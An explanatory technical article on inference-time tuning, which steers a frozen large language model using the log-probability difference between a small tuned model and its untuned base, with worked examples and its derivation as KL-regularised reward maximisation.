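# Inference-time tuning: steering a frozen language model with the predictions of a small tuned model

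## What it means to tune a model without changing its weights

Inference-time tuning changes a large language model's behaviour by adjusting its output probabilities as it generates text. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. The adjustment comes from two smaller models: a small base model, which has had only general training, and a small tuned model, which is the same model after further training on some task or style. At every step, the difference between the two small models' predictions shifts the large model's prediction. The resulting text resembles what the large model would have written if it had been fine-tuned.

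*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, October 2023) calls the method emulated fine-tuning. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, January 2024) describes almost the same procedure and calls it proxy-tuning. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) uses "inference-time tuning" as a name for both.

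### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

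A decoding rule then picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely tokens. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens and the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The figures here are invented:

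| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.665 | −0.408 | 0.90 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.245 | −1.408 | 0.08 |
| home | 0 | 0.090 | −2.408 | 0.02 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. In each row it equals the logit minus 2.408. Softmax gives the same result when every score shifts by the same amount, so logits and log-probabilities are interchangeable as inputs to it. Papers that describe the method as adding logits and papers that describe it as adding log-probabilities therefore describe the same method. Adding to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to the other tokens, and an increase of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to them.

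A language model's weights affect its text only through the probability distribution they produce for each next token. If another calculation produced the same distribution as a tuned model at every step, a reader could not tell their outputs apart. Inference-time tuning therefore uses two small models to adjust the large model's distributions without changing its weights. Switching off the small models restores the original behaviour.

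### What pretraining and fine-tuning each do

Developers build most current models in two stages, which *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) calls pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues a document fluently but often fails to answer a question, because a question in a document may well be followed by another question. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human preferences, or both. Fine-tuning is the broader term for any further training, including on a narrow task or a specialist field.

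Scores that Lin and colleagues report for Llama 3.0 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, suggest what pretraining and tuning each contribute. Tuning raises the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 34.5 to 76.6, and slightly lowers its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.7 to 64.9. This fits the common view that knowledge comes from pretraining and that tuning mostly shapes how the model uses it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, also rises from 55.6 to 81.1, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether tuning taught the model arithmetic or made usable what it had already learned.

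KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, puts a number on how far tuning has moved a distribution. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over every token y. In words: take the logarithm of how much more likely P makes each token than Q does, and average those logarithms using P's probabilities. With the tuned column of the table as P and the original probabilities as Q, the three terms are 0.272, −0.090 and −0.030, which sum to about 0.15. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it grows without limit when Q gives almost no probability to a token that P favours. It is also lopsided. Swap P and Q in the example and the answer is 0.21, so the order matters whenever a paper quotes a figure. KL divergence belongs in an account of inference-time tuning because one can read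 the method as maximising a reward while paying a penalty for KL divergence from the large base model.

### Why not fine-tune the large model itself

The most obvious obstacle to fine-tuning a large model is cost. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of the Falcon family, where a group might be able to fine-tune the model with 7 billion weights but not the one with 180 billion. Cheaper methods update only a small number of weights, but they still require loading the large model and training it.

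They also need access to the weights, which many developers keep private. Liu and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example of a model that outsiders cannot fine-tune directly. Inference-time tuning needs less access, because it works from the model's output probabilities. But developers can withhold those too, and Liu and colleagues end their proxy-tuning paper by urging companies to share them.

The third difficulty is that base models go out of date, and their replacements come untuned. Chijiwa and colleagues give the example of the open versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which developers trained first on 400 million image–text pairs, then on 2 billion, then on 5 billion. The Llama series has also had both major and minor updates. Anyone who had tuned an early version for a particular job faced the same work again with each release. For groups that serve a single language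 or profession and have little money for training, repeating the tuning can be a bigger problem than the cost of any one run. A small tuned model that can steer successive large models would spare them most of this work.

*Task arithmetic* is another way to reuse old tuning, by changing the network's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) describes subtracting a model's pretrained weights from its tuned weights and adding the difference to any model of the same architecture. Lin and colleagues used such a difference to carry instruction tuning from Llama 3.0 8B to Llama 3.1 8B. Adding weights one by one requires two networks of the same shape, and methods that edit activations, the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its logits, require matching dimensions, so neither can directly carry tuning from a small model to a much larger one. Two 2026 papers, *Transporting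 Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* by Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, relax this limit by moving weight changes between networks of different widths. However, the procedure of Rinaldi and colleagues uses activations from both networks and writes new weights into the target, so it can't be used on a private model.

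### The forerunners

The arithmetic predates both founding papers. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used it in *DExperts* to control attributes of generated text, chiefly toxicity and sentiment. For toxicity, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the "expert", on about 1.4 million public comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another, the "anti-expert", on about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. As an unmodified GPT-2 Large generated text, they added the expert's logits to that model's logits and subtracted the anti-expert's. A token ended up with a high probability only if the base model and the expert both gave it a high probability and the anti-expert did not.

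Subtracting the anti-expert's predictions mattered a good deal. When GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of an innocuous prompt, the chance that at least one was toxic was 52%. Using the non-toxic expert alone lowered this only to 46%, while adding twice the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's predictions to the base model's lowered it to 13%. The expert had evidently kept much of the behaviour it shared with the base model, and the subtraction isolated the part the researchers wanted to change.

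Two further results from *DExperts* made the later method conceivable by showing that the steering models could be smaller than the model they steered and did not have to come from its weights. An expert and anti-expert built on GPT-2 Small steered GPT-2 Large about as well as a pair built on GPT-2 Large did. *DExperts* also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and toxicity fell to about the same level.

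*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) uses the subtraction without any tuning. It builds on the observation that small models repeat themselves and lose coherence more often than large ones. The method scores each token by its log-probability under a large model, such as OPT-13B, minus its log-probability under a small one, such as OPT-125M. This favours whatever the large model has learned and the small one has not. The "expert" in contrastive decoding is the large untuned model, whereas in *DExperts* and proxy-tuning it is a tuned model.

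Subtraction alone can favour nonsensical tokens. In one example from Li and colleagues, the best-scoring token was "NetMessage". The large model assigned it a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower, and the score depends only on the ratio between the two. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. Inference-time tuning also relies on ratios between models, so it carries the same risk.

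The general idea is a little older. According to the proxy-tuning paper, Dou and colleagues briefly explored combining the logits of several models in 2019 to adapt machine translation to new subject areas.

### Two papers with different purposes

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning changed which models are subtracted and for what purpose. *DExperts* subtracts the predictions of a model trained on undesirable text from those of a model trained on desirable text, to control a single attribute. The newer papers subtract an untuned small model's predictions from those of its tuned version. The difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed in the small model's predictions, including tone, format and skill, so adding it to a larger model's predictions serves as a substitute for fine-tuning the larger model as a whole.

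Mitchell and colleagues, at Stanford, wanted emulated fine-tuning chiefly as a research tool. Many researchers believed that knowledge comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning only filters it, but few had tested this, because ordinary models go through both stages at the same size. Emulated fine-tuning can combine the pretraining of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model with the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight one, or the reverse, so researchers can see which abilities depend on which stage. In their experiments, using a larger model for pretraining mainly improved factual accuracy, and using a larger one for fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness, with GPT-4 judging both.

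One example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model spread its probability over his birth year and two cities. The small tuned model answered with a place, as the user wanted, but did not favor the correct city over the other. The large base model favored the correct city but had no particular tendency to answer the question as asked. Adding the difference between the two small models' predictions to the large model's prediction produced the correct city.

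The paper calls this direction, from small-scale tuning to a large base model, "up-scaling". The opposite direction, "down-scaling", is useful only for experiments, because it requires a large tuned model, and anyone who has one would do better to use it directly. The paper presents up-scaling, the direction with a practical use, as a special case of a more general tool.

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, wanted a substitute for tuning that people could use if they lacked a large budget or access to the weights. They tested it on general instruction-following, adaptation to computer code, and training for specific tasks such as trivia questions and arithmetic. They also tried it on GPT-3.5, whose weights they never saw. They say, fairly, that the Stanford group mainly treated the equation as a way to disentangle the two stages and did not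 measure it on existing benchmarks. The proxy-tuning experiments are more useful to someone deciding whether to run the method, because they compare it with direct tuning on standard tests. The emulated fine-tuning paper provides the theory of why the sum should work.

*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the same sum for a different purpose. In forecasting research, when a model is asked to predict a past event, its training data may already include the outcome. The paper uses two small models trained on different data, and the difference between their predictions shifts the large model's predictions towards those it would have made if it had been trained on other data.

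## The procedure, token by token

The method runs the large base model, the small base model and the small tuned model side by side. In the basic version they share one vocabulary, so each token's score in one model can be matched with its scores in the other two. The method involves no training, only arithmetic on three lists of scores, each as long as the vocabulary.

### The loop

1. Give each model the prompt, followed by whatever answer text the loop has produced so far.
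2. Run each model once to get its log-probability for every possible next token.
3. For every token, subtract the small base model's log-probability from the small tuned model's. This difference is the offset.
4. Add the offset to the large base model's log-probability for the same token.
5. Apply softmax to the sums, which gives a new next-token distribution.
6. Choose a token from that distribution, greedily or by sampling.
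7. Append the chosen token to all three contexts and go back to step 2, unless the token ends the answer or the answer has reached its length limit.

Step 7 keeps all three models on the same text. The small models only score possible next tokens for text generated from the combined distribution, so changing one token alters every later prediction of all three models.

A modest number of changed tokens can therefore redirect a whole answer. In their instruction-following experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the offset changed the large base model's top choice at 13.5% of positions on arithmetic problems and 24.6% on prompts designed to elicit toxic text, most often near the start of an answer. For a word problem about selling eggs, Llama 2 13B alone answered "$16". With the offset, it first wrote a sentence of working and then reached the correct answer, $18. Steering only the first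 few tokens had limited effect, because the base model tended to revert to endless repetition.

Northeastern University's teaching notebook *Proxy Tuning* implements the loop in a few dozen lines of Python. The steering takes one line, which adds the expert's logits to the big model's and subtracts the anti-expert's. The notebook steers Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one untuned and one tuned on school arithmetic. On 50 test problems, the large base model and the small tuned model each scored 12%, and the combination scored 14%. That is a difference of one problem, so the notebook is useful as code but provides almost no evidence of how well the method works.

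### The formula

Write P_L for the large base model's next-token distribution, P_B for the small base model's and P_T for the small tuned model's, all given the text so far. For each candidate token y, the loop computes

score(y) = log P_L(y) + [log P_T(y) − log P_B(y)],

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The exponentials in softmax turn sums of logarithms into products and differences into quotients, so the same rule in product form is

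P_new(y) = (1/Z) · P_L(y) · P_T(y) / P_B(y),

where Z, the normaliser, is the sum of P_L · P_T / P_B over the whole vocabulary. The loop computes a fresh Z at every step. *DExperts* gives both forms, and there Liu and colleagues describe the ratio P_T/P_B as a scaling coefficient for each token. A ratio above 1 means that tuning made the token more likely in the small model, and a ratio below 1 means that tuning made it less likely. Some versions multiply the offset by a strength α, which is 1 in the basic method.

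Most code adds raw logits instead of log-probabilities, with the same result. At each step, a model's logits differ from its log-probabilities by a constant, the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. Using logits therefore shifts every token's score by the same total amount C. This shift multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by e^C, which cancels.

The cancellation applies only when the same constant is added to all of a model's logits. Dividing one model's logits by a temperature, a common way to make sampling more or less random, rescales the gaps between tokens' logits and so changes the result. Anyone who wants an ordinary sampling temperature should apply it once, to the combined scores.

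The formula starts from an identity for logits, which *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes out as tuned = base + (tuned − base). This is true by definition for a single model. Because nobody has the large tuned model, the method keeps the large model's base logits and uses the small pair's difference in place of the large pair's. If the two differences matched at every token, up to a constant, the loop would reproduce the large tuned model's distribution exactly. Any gap between the combined distribution and the large tuned model's comes from this substitution.

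*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* tests a cruder rule alongside the sum, in case the substitution fails. This rule uses the small models only to rank tokens. It finds the *k* tokens whose scores in one small model most exceed their scores in the other, and prevents the large model from producing them. All other scores stay the same.

### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with invented probabilities:

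| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Small base model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Small tuned model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ratio, small tuned to small base | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Weight, large base times ratio | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Result, weight divided by 0.94 | 0.255 | 0.638 | 0.106 | 1 |

Tuning multiplied the small model's probability for A by 0.4, doubled it for B and left it unchanged for C. Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by the same factors (0.4, 2 and 1) gives weights that sum to 0.94. Dividing each weight by 0.94 makes them sum to 1, apart from rounding. Greedy decoding now chooses B instead of A.

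The log form gives the same answer. The offsets, which are the logarithms of the ratios, are −0.916, 0.693 and 0. Adding them to the large base model's log-probabilities of −0.511, −1.204 and −2.303 gives scores of −1.427, −0.511 and −2.303. Raising *e* to these powers gives the weights 0.24, 0.6 and 0.1. If the small tuned model outputs raw logits that are all 5 higher than its log-probabilities, every weight grows about 148-fold, to 35.6, 89.0 and 14.8. The final probabilities don't change, because the sum of the weights grows by the same factor, to 139.5.

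Token C's probability rises slightly, from 0.1 to 0.106, although its ratio is exactly 1, because the new weights sum to 0.94 and each is divided by that sum. An offset is therefore easier to read as a change in the odds between two tokens than as a change in one token's probability. The large base model made B half as likely as A. The ratios, 2 for B and 0.4 for A, multiply those odds by 5, so B ends up 2.5 times as likely as A.

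### Two ways to group the sum

The formula has three terms, and the order of addition makes no difference to the result. It does affect how one thinks about the method. The grouping used so far is

log P_L + [log P_T − log P_B],

the large base model plus what tuning taught the small one. The other is

log P_T + [log P_L − log P_B],

the small tuned model plus what scale adds. In the example, the ratios of the large base model to the small base model are 1.2, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying the small tuned model's 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 by them gives 0.24, 0.6 and 0.1, the same weights as before. The bracket in the second grouping is the score that contrastive decoding uses, and Mitchell and colleagues call the corresponding ratio of probabilities the up-scaling ratio.

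The first grouping suggests testing whether the steered model beats the large base model, and the second whether it beats the small tuned model. When Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B with a 7B model tuned for Python, the share of programming problems with at least one working solution in ten attempts rose from 33.7% to 65.7%. The 7B Python model alone scored 68.9%, so running it by itself would have taken less compute and given a better result, which a comparison with only the large base model would not show. Liu and colleagues use the second grouping to explain the shortfall. They suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has had specialist training in code.

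The question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace from Mitchell and colleagues shows both groupings at their best. These invented probabilities match their description of the models:

| | Correct city | Wrong city | Birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Small base model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Small tuned model | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Combined | 0.768 | 0.192 | 0.04 |

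In the first grouping, tuning multiplied the small model's probability for each city by 1.92 and its probability for the year by 0.08. Applying these ratios to the large base model nearly eliminates the year. Both cities have the same ratio, so the large base model's four-to-one preference for the correct one is unchanged. In the second grouping, the small tuned model already favors a place over the year but is split evenly between the two cities. Scale multiplies the correct city's probability by 1.6 and the wrong city's by 0.4, making the correct city the most likely answer.

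The example works because the tuned and untuned small models make the same errors about the city, so those errors cancel in the offset. If tuning had pushed the small model towards the wrong city, the offset would have pushed the large model towards it too.

### Prompts

In step 1, the three models need the same question and the same answer so far, but in different formats. A chat model is trained on input in a fixed template, with special markers showing where the user's instruction begins and ends. A base model has generally had no such training.

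Liu and colleagues gave both base models the plain question, usually followed by a cue such as "Answer:". They gave the chat model the same question between its instruction markers and put the cue after the closing marker, so that it began the model's reply. All three models were then about to produce the first token of the answer. Hayase and colleagues did the same with newer models, using the proper template for the tuned OLMo 2 1B and a basic question-and-answer format for the untuned OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

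The two base models should share a prompt because, in the second grouping, the difference between them is meant to isolate the effect of scale. With different prompts, it would also include the effect of the wording. Similarly, the tuned model's prompt is wrapped in a different template, so the offset includes the effect of the template as well as the tuning, though this is harder to avoid. On TruthfulQA, a test built from misleading questions, Liu and colleagues also gave the chat model a system message, a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and safe, which they report improved chat models dramatically. The directly tuned models received it too, so the comparison with them is fair, but the improvement over the untuned models reflects both the message and the tuning.

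When the small tuned model has no chat template, all three models can take the same prompt. For code, Liu and colleagues gave all three each benchmark's own prompt unchanged. The Northeastern notebook also passes a single input to all three, a plain prompt with "Problem:" and then "Answer:", because its small tuned model is an arithmetic model and not a chat model. Adapting the notebook to a chat model requires separate inputs, because the chat template lengthens the prompt and the models' contexts no longer match in length.

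The ends of the prompts need checking too. Many tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, attach a space to the front of the following word. Hayase and colleagues note that if a prompt already ends in a space, the model can't include that space in its next token. If only one of the three prompts ends in a space, one model may favour "Canberra" while the others favour the same word with a space in front, which is a separate token. The sum would then combine scores for different continuations.

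### Stopping and choosing tokens

The offset also applies to the token that marks the end of a text, since that token is part of the vocabulary. This matters because base models often fail to stop. When asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, Llama 2 13B gave an answer, added made-up reader comments, and repeated the last one until it reached the length limit. With the offset, it wrote a complete reply and stopped.

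The loop should stop when the token chosen from the combined distribution is the end token, even if an individual model would have chosen another. The Northeastern notebook checks for it there. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping* explains that the standard generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library checks whether to stop after every token, using that call's generation settings and any extra rules the user supplies. Some chat models end a reply with a different token from the one their base version uses to end a document. A loop that takes its settings from the large base model could then run past the end of the reply, so it should check for both tokens.

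Benchmarks also have their own stopping rules. Liu and colleagues ended an answer at the first line break in the toxicity test, and at any line that opened a new function or class in one of the code tests. They also banned a few tokens, such as the Python placeholder "pass", by setting their logits to minus infinity. Such bans should be applied after the three models' logits are combined. If all three models gave a token minus infinity, the formula would subtract minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined, and one undefined logit can make every probability in the softmax undefined.

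The order of operations also matters when sampling discards unlikely tokens. In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues discarded these tokens from the large base model's distribution before adding the offset, so the offset could not restore them. This protects fluency, but it can block what tuning is supposed to add. In the later proxy-tuning experiments, a small model tuned on arithmetic had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer. The hash signs also appeared in more than 99.7% of the steered large models' answers, although Liu and colleagues describe such tokens as extremely unlikely before steering. Discarding unlikely tokens first might well have removed the hash signs.

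### Up-scaling and down-scaling

The formula allows the steered model to be larger than the tuned model, smaller, or the same size. Mitchell and colleagues write it for a base model of size N and a tuned and untuned pair of size M. In up-scaling N is larger than M, and in down-scaling it is smaller. When N equals M and both base models are the same, P_L and P_B cancel and the loop reproduces the tuned model's predictions, which is a useful check on new code.

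Down-scaling requires the model that up-scaling is meant to replace, and it runs two large models for every token. Mitchell and colleagues could not fit both 180-billion-weight Falcon models onto eight A100 graphics processors at 16-bit precision, so they stored the weights at 8 bits, which they expected to somewhat affect the quality of the text. Up-scaling needed only one of the two models, which they ran at 16 bits.

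The models needed for up-scaling are much easier to obtain. Small models take little computation to tune, and well-funded organisations freely release many large base models. Generating each token requires one run of the large model and two runs of small ones, so the small models account for a smaller share of the total computation as the size gap widens.

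## Why the result counts as KL-regularised reward maximisation

Liu and colleagues present the formula as the expert and anti-expert arithmetic of *DExperts* with a new pair of models, and no step in the loop uses a reward. Mitchell and colleagues derive the same formula from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce outputs that receive a high score, or reward. In their account, the combined distribution is the best compromise between getting a high reward, as defined by the two small models, and staying close to the large base model.

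### The objective and its solution

Developers who tune a language model with reinforcement learning usually want it to produce answers that a reward function r scores highly, while staying close to a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain that if the model doesn't have to stay close to the reference, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text. A model trained towards that distribution loses variety and fluency, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse.

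KL-regularised reward maximisation prevents the collapse by charging for distance from the reference model. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the distribution P that maximises

J(P) = Σ P(y) · r(y) − β · KL(P ‖ P_ref).

Here y ranges over the possible outputs, P_ref is the reference model's distribution, and β is a positive number that sets the penalty per unit of divergence. An output can be a single token or a whole answer, since the algebra is the same for both.

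The problem has an exact solution, which comes from rewriting J as a constant minus a KL divergence:

1. Write out the divergence, so that J(P) = Σ P(y) · [r(y) − β log (P(y) / P_ref(y))].
2. Replace r(y) with β log exp(r(y)/β), which is the same number. The two logarithms then merge, giving J(P) = −β Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / (P_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].
3. The product P_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) need not sum to 1. Call its sum over all outputs Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, P\*(y) = (1/Z) · P_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).
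4. Put Z · P\*(y) in place of the product. The logarithm of Z comes out of the sum, leaving J(P) = β log Z − β · KL(P ‖ P\*).

Z depends on the reward, the reference model and β, but not on P, so the first term is constant. The divergence in the second term is zero when P equals P\* and positive otherwise. J therefore reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at P\*. Under P\*, raising an output's reward by β makes that output about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

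*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation in full, but the result is older. Chijiwa and colleagues trace it to work by Ziebart in 2010. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for AI agents and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard statistical method for approximating probability distributions.

### A tuned model as the solution for its own reward

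The derivation goes from a reward to a model. Mitchell and colleagues also use it in reverse. Take the small tuned model's distribution P_T and the small base model's P_B, and define a reward from them:

r(y) = β log [P_T(y) / P_B(y)].

The implicit reward, r = β log(P_T/P_B), is positive for outputs that tuning made more likely and negative for outputs it made less likely. With the small base model as the reference, the solution is P_B exp(r/β)/Z. Since exp(r/β) is P_T/P_B, the numerator is P_T, which already sums to 1. Z is therefore 1, and the small tuned model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward.

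β cancels here, so its value does not affect the result. Mitchell and colleagues drop it, which amounts to setting it to 1. The implicit reward then equals the offset. In the three-token example, the implicit rewards are therefore −0.916 for A, 0.693 for B and 0 for C.

Only differences between rewards matter, because the normaliser removes any constant added to all of them, as it does with logits. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among rewards that differ only by such a constant, exactly one is a log-ratio of two distributions. It is the one for which exp(r/β) averages 1 under the reference model. In the example, 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. Chijiwa and colleagues state the same correspondence between tuned models and rewards, but their proposition mistakenly requires the reward itself to average 1. In the example, the reward averages −0.25.

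The proof assumes that the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states a weaker condition, that the reference model gives a nonzero probability to every output the tuned model can produce. A language model's softmax meets both conditions because it gives every token a nonzero probability, unless someone has banned a token or rounding has reduced a very small probability to zero.

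### Changing the reference model

To get from the small tuned model to the steered large one, keep the implicit reward and change the reference model. With β at 1, the problem is now to maximise

Σ P(y) · log [P_T(y) / P_B(y)] − KL(P ‖ P_L),

where P_L is the large base model's distribution. The general solution multiplies the new reference by the exponentiated reward, which gives P_L · P_T / P_B divided by its sum. This is the formula the loop uses. The normaliser is no longer 1, because the P_B in the ratio no longer cancels against the reference. In the example it is 0.94.

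The scores of four candidate distributions confirm the algebra:

| | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from large base | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined distribution | 0.255 | 0.638 | 0.106 | 0.208 | 0.270 | −0.062 |
| Copy of the small tuned model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.335 | −0.102 |
| Large base model left alone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.342 | 0 | −0.342 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.204 | −0.511 |

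The combined distribution scores log 0.94, or −0.062, the maximum that the derivation predicts. Copying the small tuned model gives slightly more reward but a larger divergence penalty, partly because it doubles the large base model's probability for C, which has zero reward. The large base model has no divergence penalty but puts most of its probability on A. Always choosing B is a small example of distribution collapse, with the highest reward and the worst total. The negative signs don't matter, since adding 1 to every reward would raise all four totals by 1.

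### When the small model is the optimum for a true reward

A stronger result holds if the small model's tuning had a real reward behind it, such as a score that reflects human ratings. Suppose that tuning found the exact optimum for this reward r at some β, with the small base model as the reference. Then, over whole answers,

P_T(y) = (1/Z_B) · P_B(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where Z_B is the small model's normaliser. Dividing both sides by P_B shows that the ratio P_T/P_B is exp(r/β) divided by Z_B. Multiply this ratio by P_L and normalise again. Z_B is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it disappears, leaving

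P_new(y) = (1/Z_L) · P_L(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The resulting distribution is the exact optimum for the same reward and β, with the large base model as the reference. Perfect reinforcement learning on the large model would produce the same distribution. Running the method does not require knowing the reward or β.

The example's numbers illustrate this if A, B and C stand for three complete answers with true rewards of 0, 1.609 and 0.916, and β is 1. The exponentials of these rewards are 1, 5 and 2.5. Multiplying the small base model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by them gives 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which normalise to the small tuned model's probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying the large base model's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by them gives 0.6, 1.5 and 0.25, which normalise to 0.255, 0.638 and 0.106. The loop produced the same probabilities without using the true rewards, because each true reward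 is 0.916 higher than the implicit reward for the same answer, and that constant cancels in the normalisation.

Real models meet the conditions only roughly, because training does not usually reach the exact optimum. When Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, achieved less reward than their own method at the same divergence from the reference model. This held even when PPO used the true reward, so the models it produced can't have been optimal. The loop also normalises at every token, whereas the result concerns whole answers, so sampling from the loop is an approximation.

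The reference model may also be the wrong one. In the usual procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good answers, then use the fine-tuned model as the reference for reinforcement learning. The ratio between a chat model and its pretrained base is therefore the ratio from the supervised stage multiplied by the ratio from reinforcement learning, and the result applies only to the second.

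### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule revises beliefs in light of evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. Korbak and colleagues show that the solution P\* has this form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

The correspondence is literal in one of their examples, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1. The exponentiated reward is then that probability, so the solution is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

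In inference-time tuning, the large base model provides the prior and the ratio P_T/P_B provides the evidence. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the prior favours the correct city, and the evidence lowers the probability of the birth year without distinguishing between the cities. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likens a weak KL penalty to treating an observation as absolute truth and a strong one to updating only modestly on it.

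Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from sampling from it, and they count methods that alter generation without changing the weights as sampling. This separation helps in diagnosing poor output. The evidence from the small pair may have been misleading, in which case the target itself is wrong, or the loop may have sampled inaccurately from a good target. A better sampler can fix only the second problem. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

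### The link to direct preference optimisation

The implicit reward was first used to train models. To tune a model on human preferences, developers collect pairs of answers and ask raters which they prefer. The conventional method fits a separate reward model to those choices and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

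It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

The model of raters' choices uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Rearranging the solution P\* gives r(y) = β log [P\*(y) / P_ref(y)] + β log Z. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels, leaving only β and the probabilities from the tuned and reference models. The trainer can therefore adjust the tuned model directly until its implicit reward predicts the raters' choices.

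Five of the six researchers who introduced direct preference optimisation wrote the emulated fine-tuning paper five months later. Direct preference optimisation trains a model by fitting the log-ratio to preferences, while emulated fine-tuning takes the log-ratio from a finished pair of models and uses it to steer another model. A small model tuned by direct preference optimisation, paired with the reference model from its own training, comes closest to meeting the conditions of the stronger result, because its training fits the log-ratio that the loop adds. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) builds on the same identity to transfer a weak model's alignment to a stronger model.

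There is some evidence that an implicit reward learned this way tracks quality. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation to train a model with 2.8 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job and changed it to mention a $250,000 offer and a management position. The implicit reward changed mainly at the tokens containing these errors, although the training data had compared only whole summaries. They call this a qualitative observation, and a few examples can't establish how often it holds.

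### The objection that any pair fits

The reverse construction works for any tuned model and its untuned version, provided the ratio between them is defined. Mitchell and colleagues present this generality as a strength, and their experiments depend on it. Of the three model families they tested, only the Llama 2 chat models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Vicuna models, built on Llama 1, and the Falcon chat models had learned by imitating conversations between people and chatbots. Their developers specified no reward or KL penalty, but these models still have implicit rewards because the definition requires only two distributions.

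This interpretation is therefore no evidence that the method works. If someone corrupted the small base model's weights at random, the damaged model would be the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. Adding the resulting offset to the large base model would give the exact optimum for that reward with the large model as the reference, but the text could be gibberish. Similarly, the combined distribution had to rank first in the table because the reward was the offset itself, so the table checks the algebra, not the quality of the output. *From r to Q* makes the related point that every language model is optimal for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

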